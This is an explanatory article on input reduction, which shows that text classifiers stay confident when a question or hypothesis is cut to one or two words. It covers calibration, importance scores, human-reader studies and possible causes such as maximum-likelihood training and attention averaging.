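# Why text models stay confident on meaningless fragments, and what this means for trusting explanations

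## How are a model's confidence and its minimal input defined?

In the SQuAD dataset, a model answers questions by picking out a stretch of an accompanying paragraph. One question is "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" According to the paragraph, John Jacob Astor IV invested $100,000 in 1899 so that Tesla could develop a lighting system, but Tesla used the money for his Colorado Springs experiments. In *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018) tested a neural network that gave the right answer, "Colorado Springs experiments", with a confidence of 0.78. They then deleted words from the question one at a time until only "did" remained. The network still gave the same answer, and its confidence had risen to 0.91.

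The network is a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples and then picks one of the available answers for each new input. People who rely on classifiers often want to know why they got a particular answer, and a common explanation highlights the few words that mattered most. Input reduction, the procedure that produced "did", tests this kind of explanation by deleting the unimportant words. The important words should remain and look like a reason for the answer, but "did" does not. How odd this is depends on what the figure 0.91 means and on how the procedure picks the words to delete.

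### From scores to confidence

A model's confidence is the probability it assigns to the label it predicts. The last layer of a neural classifier produces one raw score for each possible label, which can be any positive or negative number or zero. A function called softmax turns these scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of them all. Suppose a classifier decides whether one sentence contradicts another, follows from it or does neither, and its scores for some pair are 2 for "contradicts", 1 for "neither" and 0 for "follows". The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1, which add up to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier predicts "contradicts" with a confidence of 0.67.

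The probabilities depend only on the differences between the scores, so scores of 12, 11 and 10 would give the same probabilities. Because the probabilities must add up to one across the labels, a model without a "cannot tell" label can represent uncertainty about a garbled input only by spreading the probability across the labels it has, in the extreme case a third for each.

Whether anyone should believe the 0.67 is a separate matter. Calibration is the agreement between confidence and accuracy. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, illustrate it with 100 predictions, each made at a confidence of 0.8: if the model is calibrated, about 80 of them are right. Written out, perfect calibration requires

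P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1,

where Ŷ is the predicted label, Y the true one and P̂ the confidence. No finite sample can verify this exactly. In practice researchers sort predictions into bins by confidence, compare the average confidence in each bin with the share of correct answers there, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight. The result is the expected calibration error.

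The probability in that definition is taken over a population of inputs and labels, so calibration describes a model's predictions as a group, and only for that kind of input. A model that is perfectly calibrated on complete SQuAD questions could still be poorly calibrated on fragments such as "did".

A one-word question of that sort is an out-of-distribution input, a kind that the model's training data did not contain. Confidence is generally less reliable on such inputs. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) cites a large 2019 comparison in which both accuracy and calibration got worse when the test data differed from the training data. But inputs can be out-of-distribution to different degrees. Input reduction produces questions that lack a single word and are barely unusual, as well as clear cases like "Did".

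### Which words count as important

The most direct way to find out whether a word matters is to delete it and run the model again. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016), in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, scored words like this by the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. Feng and colleagues use a plainer version, which tracks the label that the model predicted, right or wrong:

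g(xᵢ) = f(y | x) − f(y | x without xᵢ)

For an input x, xᵢ is the i-th word, y is the label that the model predicts for the full input, and the model's confidence f(y | x) is the probability it assigns to that label. A word's leave-one-out importance is the drop in this confidence when the word is deleted. If deleting a word takes the confidence from 0.80 to 0.55, the word's importance is 0.25. The deleted word is not replaced by a gap or marker, so the words on either side of it become adjacent.

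A word's importance can be negative, since deleting it sometimes improves the model's prediction. Li and colleagues found many such words in film reviews. For example, their network did better on the favourable review "skip work to see it at the first opportunity" without the word "skip".

The trouble with leave-one-out is its cost. A sentence of n words takes n runs of the model, plus one for the full sentence, and a procedure that deletes words one after another has to pay again after each deletion. Feng and colleagues therefore use the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes when the numbers going into the model change slightly. Inside the network each word is a list of numbers, its embedding. Write eᵢ for the embedding of word i and ∇f for the gradient of the output with respect to it. Shrinking the embedding to zero then changes the output by roughly −eᵢ · ∇f, so the importance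 of the word is roughly

g(xᵢ) ≈ eᵢ · ∇f.

One forward pass and one backward pass through the network give this product for every word. Feng and colleagues refer to *HotFlip* (2017) for the derivation, which used gradients in a similar way to find single-character changes that cause a classifier to make mistakes.

The approximation follows a straight line from one point on a curve, so it can be very inaccurate. Suppose a model with two labels has a score gap of 5 between them, and one word accounts for the whole gap. The model's confidence is 0.993 with the word and would be 0.5 without it, so the word's true importance is 0.49. But the curve is almost flat at 0.993, so the gradient estimate is about 0.03. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026) similarly warn in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* that such shortcuts can fail when pieces of text interact nonlinearly or when the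 straight line underestimates the effect of a deletion.

Input reduction requires less accurate estimates than a heatmap, which colours each word by its importance score, because it only needs to identify the lowest-ranked word. Feng and colleagues report that the gradient and exhaustive deletion selected the same words for removal, which would make the shortcut harmless here, though they give no figures.

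Exact leave-one-out still takes a lot of computation on today's much larger models. *AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) applies the same subtraction to large language models, but it uses the log-probability of a whole response instead of one label's probability, and usually removes sentences or paragraphs instead of words. A text of 100 such pieces needs 101 forward passes. *AttriBoT* computes approximate scores up to 300 times faster by reusing stored computations, discarding unpromising passages early and using a smaller model in place of the large one.

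### The procedure and its stopping rule

With a measure of importance in hand, input reduction is short enough to write down in full.

1. Run the model on the complete input and record its prediction.
2. Score the importance of every remaining word for that prediction.
3. Delete the word with the lowest score.
4. Run the model on what remains. If the prediction is the same as in step 1, go back to step 2.
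5. If the prediction has changed, put the last word back and stop. The fragment that remains is the reduced input.

The procedure never uses the correct answer. Deletions continue as long as the model's prediction stays the same, whether its confidence rises or falls. A model's accuracy on reduced inputs therefore always equals its accuracy on the originals, so this equality is not a finding. The experiment can show how short the fragments get, how confident the model is about them, and whether people can understand them.

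Some papers call the result a minimal prediction preserving input, but it may not be the shortest possible one. The procedure stops when deleting the lowest-ranked word would change the prediction, even though deleting a different word, then or earlier, might have led to a shorter fragment. To get closer to the shortest one, Feng and colleagues add beam search, which keeps several candidate fragments at each step instead of one. It may delete any of the k least important words, provided the prediction stays the same. They set k to five because larger values gave comparable results, and they reduce the beam size as the text shrinks. With L words left, the beam size is max(1, min(5, L − 3)), so it is five at eight or more words, four at seven, and one at four or fewer.

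Beam search still may not find the shortest reduced input. A ten-word question has 1,022 shorter fragments that keep the word order, and the search tries only a fraction of them. It also often finds several different fragments of the same shortest length, so a text may have more than one minimal input.

Published software varies the procedure further. *AllenNLP Interpret* (Wallace, Tuyls and colleagues, 2019) describes a toolkit for inspecting language models that includes input reduction, and AllenNLP's *input reduction* class has a default beam size of three. TextAttack, a library of attacks on text classifiers, ranks words by actually deleting them and does not allow stop words to be deleted. These are very common words, such as "the", and they fill many of the fragments in the 2018 paper. TextAttack also skips any input that the model misclassifies, whereas the original procedure runs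 on both right and wrong predictions. Fragment lengths from different implementations are therefore not directly comparable.

### One question, word by word

A second SQuAD example shows every step. The paragraph says that the two Super Bowl teams practised at different sites, the Panthers at the San Jose State facility and the Broncos at Stanford University. The question is where the Broncos practised, and the model answers "Stanford University" at every step below. Each step has two confidences because the model predicts the answer's first and last words separately, then chooses the span with the highest product of the two probabilities. The question mark counts as a word.

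| Question at this step | Confidence, start | Confidence, end | Next deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl ? | 0.90 | 0.89 | Broncos |
| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl ? | 0.92 | 0.88 | the |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl ? | 0.91 | 0.88 | for |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl ? | 0.92 | 0.89 | Bowl |
| Where did practice the Super ? | 0.94 | 0.90 | the |
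| Where did practice Super ? | 0.93 | 0.90 | Where |
| did practice Super ? | 0.40 | 0.50 | none |

The first deletion removes "Broncos", and a person can then no longer answer the question, because two teams practised in different places and nothing else in the question distinguishes them. The model's confidence hardly changes. By the leave-one-out formula, "Broncos" has an importance of 0.90 − 0.92 = −0.02 for the start of the answer and 0.89 − 0.88 = 0.01 for the end, and the gradient ranks it last of all ten words. A heatmap of the full question would leave "Broncos" uncoloured, even though a person needs that word to answer. Feng and colleagues attribute this fault to the model and not to the importance score, which in this case correctly shows that the model does not rely on the team's name.

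The next four deletions remove little that a reader would miss, since the question is already unanswerable, and the confidences rise slightly. Deleting "Where" then lowers them to 0.40 and 0.50, and their product falls from 0.84 to 0.20. Feng and colleagues describe the confidence as staying high throughout the reduction, which is true of every line but the last. The stopping rule allows that last deletion because it requires only that the model's best guess remain "Stanford University". A rule that also set a minimum confidence would have stopped one step earlier, at "Where did practice Super ?", which is at least recognizably about a place. The Tesla example could still be reduced to "did" under such a rule, since its confidence went up.

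### What stays whole

In both examples, the model still received the complete paragraph. All three tasks in Feng and colleagues' main experiments similarly pair a text with another input, and input reduction shortens only one of the two.

For reading comprehension on SQuAD, the method shortens the question and leaves the paragraph unchanged. The predicted answer span must stay exactly the same, so an answer one word longer counts as a change. The model is the Document Reader from the DrQA system.

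SNLI is a dataset for textual entailment, the task behind the softmax example above. Given a premise and a hypothesis, a model predicts whether the hypothesis follows from the premise (entailment), contradicts it, or does neither (neutral). Words are removed only from the hypothesis. One premise describes a well-dressed man and woman dancing in the street, and the hypothesis is "Two man is dancing on the street", which the model labels a contradiction with a confidence of 0.977. It gives the same label to "dancing" alone, with a confidence of 0.706, although the people in the premise are dancing.

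In visual question answering, on the VQA dataset, the model answers a question about an image. The reduction removes words from the question and leaves the image unchanged. When "What color is the flower?" is reduced to "flower?", the model still answers "yellow". The paper reports the confidences for this example twice, once as a fall from 0.827 to 0.819 and once as a rise from 0.847 to 0.918.

Feng and colleagues chose tasks with paired inputs because a question or hypothesis of one or two words obviously contains too little information for a person to choose an answer. This makes the results harder to interpret, because the model also sees the other input intact, and a full paragraph or picture may already narrow down the answer considerably. They also applied input reduction to sentiment analysis and to Quizbowl, a trivia game, which have no second input, and report similar results.

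## How short can a text become, and can people still use it?

Feng and colleagues ran input reduction on the validation sets of SQuAD, SNLI and VQA, which contain labelled examples that were not used to train the models. On average, about two words of each question or hypothesis remained. "Did" for the Tesla question and "flower?" for the question about the picture are typical results.

| Dataset | Model | Accuracy on full inputs (%) | Average words left | Confidence after reduction |
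|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | Document Reader (DrQA) | 77.41 | 2.27 | slightly lower |
| SNLI | BiMPM | 85.71 | 1.50 | slightly lower |
| VQA | Show, Ask, Attend, and Answer | 61.61 | 2.30 | higher |

All three models predate pretrained language models such as BERT. The Document Reader uses a recurrent network to process the paragraph word by word in both directions. BiMPM (Bilateral Multi-Perspective Matching) does the same with the premise and the hypothesis, then compares the two in several ways. The VQA model converts the image and the question into lists of numbers and uses both to weight the regions of the image. The table shows lengths from before Feng and colleagues fine-tuned the models to be less confident about fragments.

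These lengths include punctuation, so some fragments have even fewer actual words than the counts suggest. "What did Tesla establish following his Colorado experiments?" became "experiments ?", which counts as two words. "Where was the Manned Spacecraft Center located?" became "Where". For a picture of a skier, "what color is the skiers backpack" became "color", and the model still answered "black".

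The evidence on confidence is weaker than the evidence on length. Feng and colleagues plot the distribution of confidence before and after reduction and describe the change in words, but they give no averages. Two distributions can look alike even if many individual confidences rise and many others fall. Confidence falls a long way in some of the published examples, including "dancing" and the last step of the Broncos question. The plots support the claim that models are about as confident overall on fragments as on full inputs, but it is unknown how many individual texts keep their confidence.

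Fragments made with one network also often get the same label from another. Feng and colleagues took fifty reduced SNLI inputs from each of the three classes, all made with BiMPM, and gave them to a different network, the Decomposable Attention Model. It predicted the same label 81.3% of the time, compared with about a third for random guessing.

### The test with human readers

A two-word fragment is a problem for explanations only if people cannot see why it should lead to the answer. To test this, Feng and colleagues sampled 200 examples per task that the model had classified correctly. One group of crowd workers did the task with the original inputs and a separate group with the reduced ones, so nobody looking at a fragment could remember the full input. The model's accuracy on this sample is 100% with either version.

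In a further test, workers saw the original with two shortened versions of the same length, one made by input reduction and the other by random deletion. They chose the shortened version they preferred. If input reduction keeps more of what people consider important, workers should choose its version clearly more than half the time.

| Task | Human accuracy, original (%) | Human accuracy, reduced (%) | Prefer reduced to random (%) |
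|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | 80.58 | 31.72 | 53.70 |
| SNLI, entailment | 76.40 | 27.66 | 42.31 |
| SNLI, neutral | 55.40 | 52.66 | 50.64 |
| SNLI, contradiction | 76.20 | 60.60 | 49.87 |
| VQA | 76.11 | 40.60 | 61.60 |

The SQuAD figures are F1 scores, which give partial credit for an answer that shares words with the correct one.

Feng and colleagues conclude that the fragments lack the information to support any prediction. The results on SQuAD and entailment fit this conclusion well, with human accuracy dropping by almost 49 points on both. A person who reads "Where" above a paragraph about the space programme can pick out a place, but cannot tell which place the question was about. In the entailment example, the hypothesis "there are vehicles" was reduced to "are", which gives no reason to think that it follows from the premise "trucks racing".

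The neutral and contradiction rows don't fit nearly as well. Accuracy on neutral pairs falls by less than three points, but it had little room to fall, because workers disagreed with the dataset's label almost half the time even when they saw the full hypothesis. Accuracy on contradictions falls by about 16 points but stays above 60%. Some of the published fragments suggest why. One premise describes a man in a black shirt playing a guitar, and the hypothesis "the man is wearing a blue shirt" was reduced to "blue". In another, a man with his mouth open is adjusting dials, and "a man is sleeping" was reduced to "sleeping". In both cases a reader can see the conflict from the remaining word, which is not true of "dancing".

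Accuracy on a single label can be misleading, since people may have a habitual answer for puzzling fragments. A worker who calls everything a contradiction gets every contradiction right and everything else wrong. If someone's answers don't depend on the input, their accuracies on the three labels add up to 100% on average, whichever label they favour. The three SNLI accuracies add up to 141% for the reduced inputs and 208% for the originals. So people did get some information from the fragments, and by this rough measure they kept a little over a third of their advantage over guessing.

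VQA lies in between. Some of its fragments are shorter versions of the question, such as "man riding" for "what is the man riding" and "kind of pants wearing" for "what kind of pants is the girl wearing". Other questions have yes-or-no answers, so a worker who sees only "cars" from "are the cars lights on" can be right by luck.

The workers' choices in the preference test also varied more than Feng and colleagues suggest when they call them "almost fifty-fifty". That description fits SQuAD and two of the SNLI classes, but in VQA people preferred the model's fragment 61.60% of the time. The paper does not report how many judgements each percentage is based on. If there was one per example and workers had no preference, a result from 200 examples would usually fall within seven points of 50%, so the VQA preference is probably real. A single SNLI class would have only about 67 examples and a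 margin of about twelve points, so the 42.31% for entailment could be noise.

The experiment did not measure how sure people were. Feng and colleagues write that humans could not answer from these fragments with high confidence, but the workers gave only answers and preferences. An accuracy of 60.60% on contradictions could come from workers who were certain about "blue" and guessed on "dancing", or from workers who were unsure about every fragment. The main contrast therefore compares models' confidence with people's accuracy.

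### Arithmetic problems and essays

Feng and colleagues give no lengths, confidences or human results for sentiment analysis and Quizbowl, their two tasks that use a single text as input, so the details on single texts have to come from other work.

Newcomb and Kalita (2022), in *Explaining Math Word Problem Solvers*, applied the idea to a recurrent network that translates school arithmetic problems into equations. Placeholders such as "number0" stand for the numbers. Deleting 22 words from one problem left "his number0 each his number1 many", and the network still produced the correct equation with 99% confidence. Across all the problems that the network could solve from the full text, deletion removed an average of 62.3% of the words (median 68.1%) before the answer became wrong. A typical problem therefore needed about a third of its words, a much less extreme reduction than on SQuAD.

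The 99% is less impressive than it looks. Newcomb and Kalita compute confidence as the average probability of the symbols in the equation, and warn that it is very high for almost every input, even when the answer is wrong. In one problem, Emily has some cards, her father gives her more, and Bruce has some apples. The solver still gets it right when only "number0 . number1 . Bruce number2 apples ." remains, with a confidence of 0.995. Deleting "Bruce" makes the equation wrong, but the confidence falls only to 0.944.

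This also affects the order in which words are deleted. For the first several steps of the Emily problem, the confidences differ only in the sixth decimal place, and these differences determine which word is deleted next. Newcomb and Kalita say that the uniformly high confidence makes their reduction results less credible.

Newcomb and Kalita call the reduced problems nonsensical to humans, but they did not ask any. "His number0 each his number1 many" may give a person some help, because it has only two numbers to combine and, as they note elsewhere, "each" may signal multiplication or division. The solver does need some of the words, since its accuracy fell from 85.7% to 55.3% when they removed all nouns and verbs from the test problems, and to 12.2% when they left only the number placeholders. A solver that understood the story should do much worse than 55.3% without nouns and verbs, so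 the conclusion that it relies on a few trigger words is reasonable even if the confidence figures are weak evidence.

Automatic essay scoring tolerates less deletion. In *AES Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (2021), a BERT model kept at least 95% of its original scoring performance after the least important quarter of the words was removed. Other scoring models tolerated more deletion, and the scores seemed to depend on 30 to 50% of the words. One sample with 40% of its words missing still contains the readable sentence "In the end patience rewards better than impatience". Performance was measured as agreement over a whole set of essays, so individual scores may have changed, whereas input reduction requires every prediction to stay the same.

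### Why sentiment may be different

A reader needs the words "where", "practice" and "Broncos" together to say where the Broncos practised, but a single word can often convey sentiment. "Excellent" is praise even on its own, and a long review may contain several such words. Deleting nearly all of a review can therefore still leave something that a person would accept as a reason for the label.

In *Adapt or Get Left Behind*, Rietzler, Stabinger and colleagues (2019) used input reduction to find the causes of errors in BERT models. The models read a sentence from a restaurant or laptop review together with a target phrase, and label the opinion expressed about the target as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers compared a standard BERT model with versions that had further training on restaurant or laptop reviews. They write that most of the fragments they discuss allow "a meaningful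 interpretation".

One sentence describes an excellent sauce with "dabs of real mozzarella", which is the target. All three models reduced the sentence to "excellent" and predicted a positive opinion, although the correct label is neutral. The fragment makes the mistake obvious, because the praise was for the sauce. With "The staff should be a bit more friendly", the standard model kept "friendly" and wrongly predicted a positive opinion, while the restaurant version kept "should" and correctly predicted a negative one. Rietzler and colleagues explain that "should be" is common in opinionated text, which is plausible, but someone who saw only "staff" and "should" might not guess that the staff were unfriendly.

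This is weaker evidence for readable fragments than the 2018 experiment is for unreadable ones. The researchers picked the eleven examples to discuss particular errors, and only they judged the fragments, already knowing the full sentences. They also never deleted the target phrase, so the model always had more text than the quoted fragment.

A method closely related to input reduction gives similar fragments for beer reviews. In *What made you do this?*, Carter, Mueller and colleagues (2018) trained networks to predict a reviewer's rating of a beer's aroma. Their procedure replaces the words of a review one at a time with an uninformative average value, starting with the least important, until none are left. It then restores them in reverse order until the predicted rating exceeds a threshold of 0.85. Every fragment therefore keeps a high score, which the stopping rule of Feng and colleagues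 does not guarantee. The most frequent fragments included "smell amazing wonderful" and "grapefruit mango pineapple", which both look like good reasons for a high aroma rating. One network also produced "delicious" and "very nice", which are clearly praise but might be about the taste. Carter and colleagues infer that this network is worse at distinguishing praise for the aroma from other praise.

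In some of the reviews, a human annotator had also marked the sentences about the aroma. When Carter and colleagues gave a network only these sentences, its rating often dropped too far to preserve the original decision. Text that is enough for a person can therefore be too little for a model, the reverse of the SQuAD result.

### What people can do with a few words of a review

Several experiments have tested whether people can recover a sentiment label from a few words. In *The Explanation Game*, Treviso and Martins (2020) showed two annotators a handful of words, in shuffled order, from each of 200 film reviews in the IMDB dataset, where reviews average 280 words. One method chose the words by repeatedly erasing the word with the most weight in the model. With five words chosen this way, the annotators got the label right 86.25% of the time and marked themselves as unsure in 5% of cases.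 With five words chosen by gradient, they were right 73% of the time and unsure in 17% of cases.

They also trained a word selector together with a simple model that predicted the classifier's output from the selected words. The selector chose an average of 2.7 words per film review, barely more than the 2018 fragments contain, and the human annotators guessed the classifier's label 96.75% of the time. The same approach failed with human readers on SNLI, where two other annotators saw the full hypothesis and an average of 2.8 words from the premise. These annotators matched the classifier in only 58% of cases and were unsure about 65% of them.

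The contrast fits the idea that single words can preserve sentiment but not a relation between two sentences, though Treviso and Martins shortened the premise, whereas Feng and colleagues shortened the hypothesis. Treviso and Martins' selector was also trained to make the label recoverable, sometimes had access to the label itself, and could not choose stop words. Input reduction does not aim to make the label recoverable, and it can keep stop words. The 96.75% result therefore shows how much sentiment three well-chosen words can convey, but it does not show whether input reduction would choose similar words.

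The choice of words seems to matter more than their number. *Are Shortest Rationales the Best Explanations for Human Understanding?* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that selects a fixed share of the words in a film review and classifies the review using only those words. The researchers took 100 reviews that the model classified correctly and showed crowd workers the model's selections, which ranged from 10% to 50% of the words. Other workers, as a control, saw the same share of words chosen at random. No worker saw the same review twice.

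When shown 10% of a review, people recovered the label with an accuracy of 0.61 from the model's words and 0.63 from random ones. The difference is small, but the model's selection clearly gave no advantage at that length. Longer selections did help, and the benefit began to level off at about 40% of the review. A tenth of a full-length review is usually far more than five words, yet these readers did much worse than Treviso and Martins's annotators. The two accuracies are not strictly comparable, because the datasets and the readers differ. Even so, a fragment of a review is evidently not readable just because the task is to judge sentiment. Shen and colleagues point out that a selection can include "life affirming" and miss the "not" before it, much as BERT kept "friendly" and lost "should be a bit more".

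Shen and colleagues also asked the workers to rate their confidence on a five-point scale, which the 2018 study did not do. With 10% of the words, the model's selections left people no more confident than random selections did. Good enough excerpts can make people confident. In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020), people read passages from film reviews that others had marked as the evidence. They were right 99% of the time, with an average confidence of 3.44 out of 4.

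None of these studies ran input reduction on a single-text classifier and then gave the resulting fragments to readers. Such an experiment would need to check which label the classifier gives an empty input, a control that matters less for question answering. A sentiment classifier must give every input one of its two or three labels, even an empty one. If it labels an empty review positive, a positive review may keep its label no matter how many words are deleted, and the last remaining word may have contributed nothing.

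A model may keep its prediction even when the input tells it nothing, and some procedures check for this. *Discovering Highly Influential Shortcut Reasoning* (2023) masks words in tweets and sentence pairs, and separately handles texts whose prediction stays the same when every word is masked. Carter and colleagues return no fragment if an average, uninformative input already passes the threshold, because no part of the text is then responsible for the decision. The same problem could affect results on SNLI, which has three labels. Feng and colleagues do not report what BiMPM predicts for an empty hypothesis, so some of its one-word fragments may show only which label the model gives when the hypothesis contains almost no information.

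## Why would a model be sure about a fragment?

An SNLI classifier has to give even an empty hypothesis one of its three labels, but it could do so with a confidence of about a third. An explanation of the 2018 results therefore has to cover both why the label survives the deletions and why its probability stays high. Feng and colleagues mainly blame maximum-likelihood training, the standard way to train a classifier, which they say leaves models without accurate estimates of uncertainty. Other causes could produce the same fragments, and we would expect different results depending on the cause if we changed the model, the kind of training or the way of deleting words.

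### No label for nonsense

BiMPM has to choose one of its three labels, so it cannot reject "dancing" as a hypothesis. Every training example came with a label, so the training data contained no hypotheses it should have rejected. As a result, training never penalized the model for answering confidently on a meaningless input.

Experiments on image classifiers suggest that this forced choice is only part of the explanation. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, fed 10,000 images of random noise to networks trained on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. They counted an error whenever a network gave any digit a probability above 0.5. A network with a softmax layer made this error on 98.35% of the images, with an average confidence of 92.8%. They then replaced softmax with ten independent yes-or-no outputs, which let the network reject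 an image by keeping all ten close to zero. The error rate fell to 68%, so removing the forced choice prevented a little under a third of the errors. The average confidence on the remaining errors was still 87.9%.

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) tried to train networks to recognize nonsense. They searched for unrecognizable images that a network classified with high confidence, added them to the training set under a new "fooling" label, retrained the network and searched again. This did not help on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. After fifteen rounds, when the fooling images made up a quarter of the training set, the search still found images that the network classified as digits with 99.99% confidence. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, retraining lowered the network's median confidence in the images found from 88.1%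 to 11.7%. Nguyen and colleagues suspect that retraining worked better there because the artificial patterns were easier to tell apart from photographs than from digits.

By that reasoning, a text classifier should easily learn to reject one-word questions because they are so short. A fragment like "Where did the practice for the Super Bowl ?" would be harder to reject because it is nearly as long as a normal question.

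Forced choice also leaves the high confidence unexplained, since the model could still split the probability evenly.

### Training that rewards certainty

Maximum-likelihood training minimizes −log p, where p is the probability the model gives the correct label. This loss is 0.22 at a probability of 0.8, 0.01 at 0.99 and 0.001 at 0.999. The loss never reaches zero, so the model can always reduce it by becoming more confident, even on examples it already gets right. The easiest way to do this is to enlarge all the label scores. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the top label a probability of 0.67, and multiplying them by five raises this to 0.99 without changing the prediction.

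Guo and colleagues observed the effect in a 110-layer network they trained on the CIFAR-100 image dataset. Late in training, its loss on test images rose while its error rate on the same images fell from 29% to 27%. The network was getting better at classifying images, but its probabilities were becoming less accurate. *Calibrating Deep Neural Networks using Focal Loss* (2020) confirms the link between this kind of overfitting and poor calibration, and traces it to the loss's tendency to magnify the network's weights.

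Guo and colleagues also found that larger networks were worse calibrated, though they do not claim that size is the cause. Size may matter less in newer designs. *Uncertainty Calibration and its Application to Object Detection* (2023) cites a later comparison, which included transformers, in which greater capacity did not necessarily worsen calibration.

If overfitting explains why a model is confident on fragments, a copy from early in training should be less prone to the problem. Feng and colleagues tested this with the Document Reader, their SQuAD model. They saved a copy after every epoch (a full pass through the training data) and ran input reduction on each one. The earlier copies gave similar results to the later ones. They conclude that better convergence cannot solve the problem by itself and that models need a training objective that takes uncertainty into account.

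The test shows that short fragments don't depend on overfitting late in training. It is weaker evidence about confidence, which the paper doesn't report by epoch. Input reduction stops when the predicted label changes, and enlarging all the scores by the same factor never changes that label. If a late copy of the model differed from an early one only in having scores three times as large, both would give every fragment the same label, but the late copy would be much more confident. Overfitting could therefore have a large effect on confidence even if fragment lengths are similar at every epoch. Ruling that out would require measuring the average confidence on fragments after each epoch.

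The test also doesn't rule out maximum-likelihood training in general as a cause, since even the earliest copy had already had a full epoch of it. But that explanation is incomplete too, because it doesn't account for why the scores stay far apart when most of the words are missing. A model that is overconfident on complete questions, meaning that its confidence exceeds its accuracy on them, could still become hesitant once "Broncos" is removed.

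### Words that add up

One possible reason is how the model combines evidence. A bag-of-words model, the simplest text classifier, gives each word a fixed weight and adds up the weights, ignoring word order. In a made-up example, a model with two labels, positive and negative, reads the restaurant review "excellent meal though rather expensive". "Excellent" has a weight of 3.0, "meal" 0.2, "though" and "rather" −0.1 each, and "expensive" −0.3. The total, 2.7, is the gap between the positive and negative scores. Softmax turns that gap into a confidence of 0.937 in the positive label.

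| Remaining text | Score | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| excellent meal though rather expensive | 2.7 | 0.937 |
| excellent meal though rather | 3.0 | 0.953 |
| excellent meal rather | 3.1 | 0.957 |
| excellent meal | 3.2 | 0.961 |
| excellent | 3.0 | 0.953 |

Input reduction removes the words with negative weights first, because deleting them strengthens the prediction. The model ends up more confident about one word than about the whole review. It has no term for missing words, so it scores "excellent" as a complete one-word review. Neither overfitting nor strange inputs are involved here.

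Larger weights make confidence even less sensitive to deletion. If every weight in the example were three times as large, the full review would score 8.1, with a confidence of 0.9997. It could then lose 5.1 points and still have a confidence of 0.953. Maximum-likelihood training tends to enlarge the weights, which lets a model lose more evidence and stay confident, so the two mechanisms reinforce each other.

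Adding up word weights would explain a model's confidence in fragments made of strong words, such as the "smell amazing wonderful" that Carter and colleagues found in beer reviews. It would not explain confidence in "did", or in "the based", which is what remained of "Where was the Central Secretariat based?" It also implies that words keep the same ranking as others are removed, because a word's weight does not depend on its neighbours. But when Feng and colleagues reduced a question about a company that won a free advertisement, the Document Reader's ranking changed, and "advertisement" went from the most important word at one step to the least important at the next.

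Transformers, the design behind BERT and today's large language models, do not add up word weights either. Their attention mechanism combines the words' contributions in a weighted average. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) prove in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* that such a network cannot represent a sum of word weights, apart from trivial cases. Their argument uses texts that repeat a single word. Each repetition should raise an additive score by the same amount, but it leaves an average of identical values unchanged.

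The proof leaves out the information about word positions that real transformers receive, so Leemann and colleagues also tested ordinary transformers. They trained them on artificial texts whose labels followed an additive rule, then gave them the word "perfect" repeated different numbers of times. The outputs barely changed with the number of repetitions. A simpler network without attention learned the rule well.

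As a better approximation they give each word two numbers, a value v and an importance s. The score of a text is

F = Σ αᵢ vᵢ, with αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼ).

A word's importance determines its share of the average, and a word on its own always gets the full share. This allows the restaurant review to get the same scores as before for a different reason. If "excellent" has a value of 3.0 and 90% of the weight, and the four other words have a value of zero and share the remaining 10%, the full review scores 2.7 and "excellent" alone scores 3.0. The other words are now neutral and lower the confidence only by diluting the average. In an additive model, deleting a word raises the confidence only if that word counted against the prediction, but in an averaging model, deleting a neutral word can raise it too.

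Averaging can also produce meaningless fragments. In one film review that Leemann and colleagues analysed, "the" had a positive value but a very low importance, so other words easily outweighed it. If "the" were the only word left, it would get all the weight and the model would predict a positive review. A positive review reduced to "the" would therefore keep its label, even though "the" had contributed almost nothing to the original prediction.

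Of these mechanisms, this one comes closest to explaining "did". The estimate for "the" is relevant to fragments because Leemann and colleagues obtained their scores from the models' outputs on texts of only two random tokens (words or pieces of words). However, they did not run input reduction, and they studied BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2, whereas the 2018 text models were recurrent networks.

### Far from the training data

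Feng and colleagues call their fragments rubbish examples. The term comes from work on images and means an input that a person would assign to no class but that a model classifies with high confidence. The standard example is the noise images that networks labelled as digits.

Goodfellow and colleagues attribute such errors to the nearly linear behaviour of neural networks. In a linear model, the score is a weighted sum of the input's numbers. If each of n numbers shifts by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the score, the score rises by εmn, where m is the average size of the weights. In an image with thousands of pixels, invisible changes can therefore add up to a large change in the score. This accounts for adversarial examples, which are inputs with small changes chosen to cause an error. Linearity also explains rubbish examples, because a linear score keeps growing as the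 input moves away from the training data.

Their experiments support the argument. A plain linear classifier with softmax also made errors on 59.8% of the noise images, so a model doesn't need to be deep to make these errors. A radial basis function (RBF) network, whose scores fade with distance from learned reference points, made none. They also list LSTMs, which both the Document Reader and BiMPM use, among the components that designers deliberately kept close to linear.

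Later work disputes the linear account of adversarial examples. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) describes two classes of simple images that a linear classifier separates perfectly. Pushing an image of one class towards the other produces an image that both the classifier and people assign to the other class, so linearity alone does not create adversarial examples. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks are unusually non-linear in the directions that lead to adversarial examples. Neither objection has much bearing on inputs far from the data, where the argument needs only that scores keep growing.

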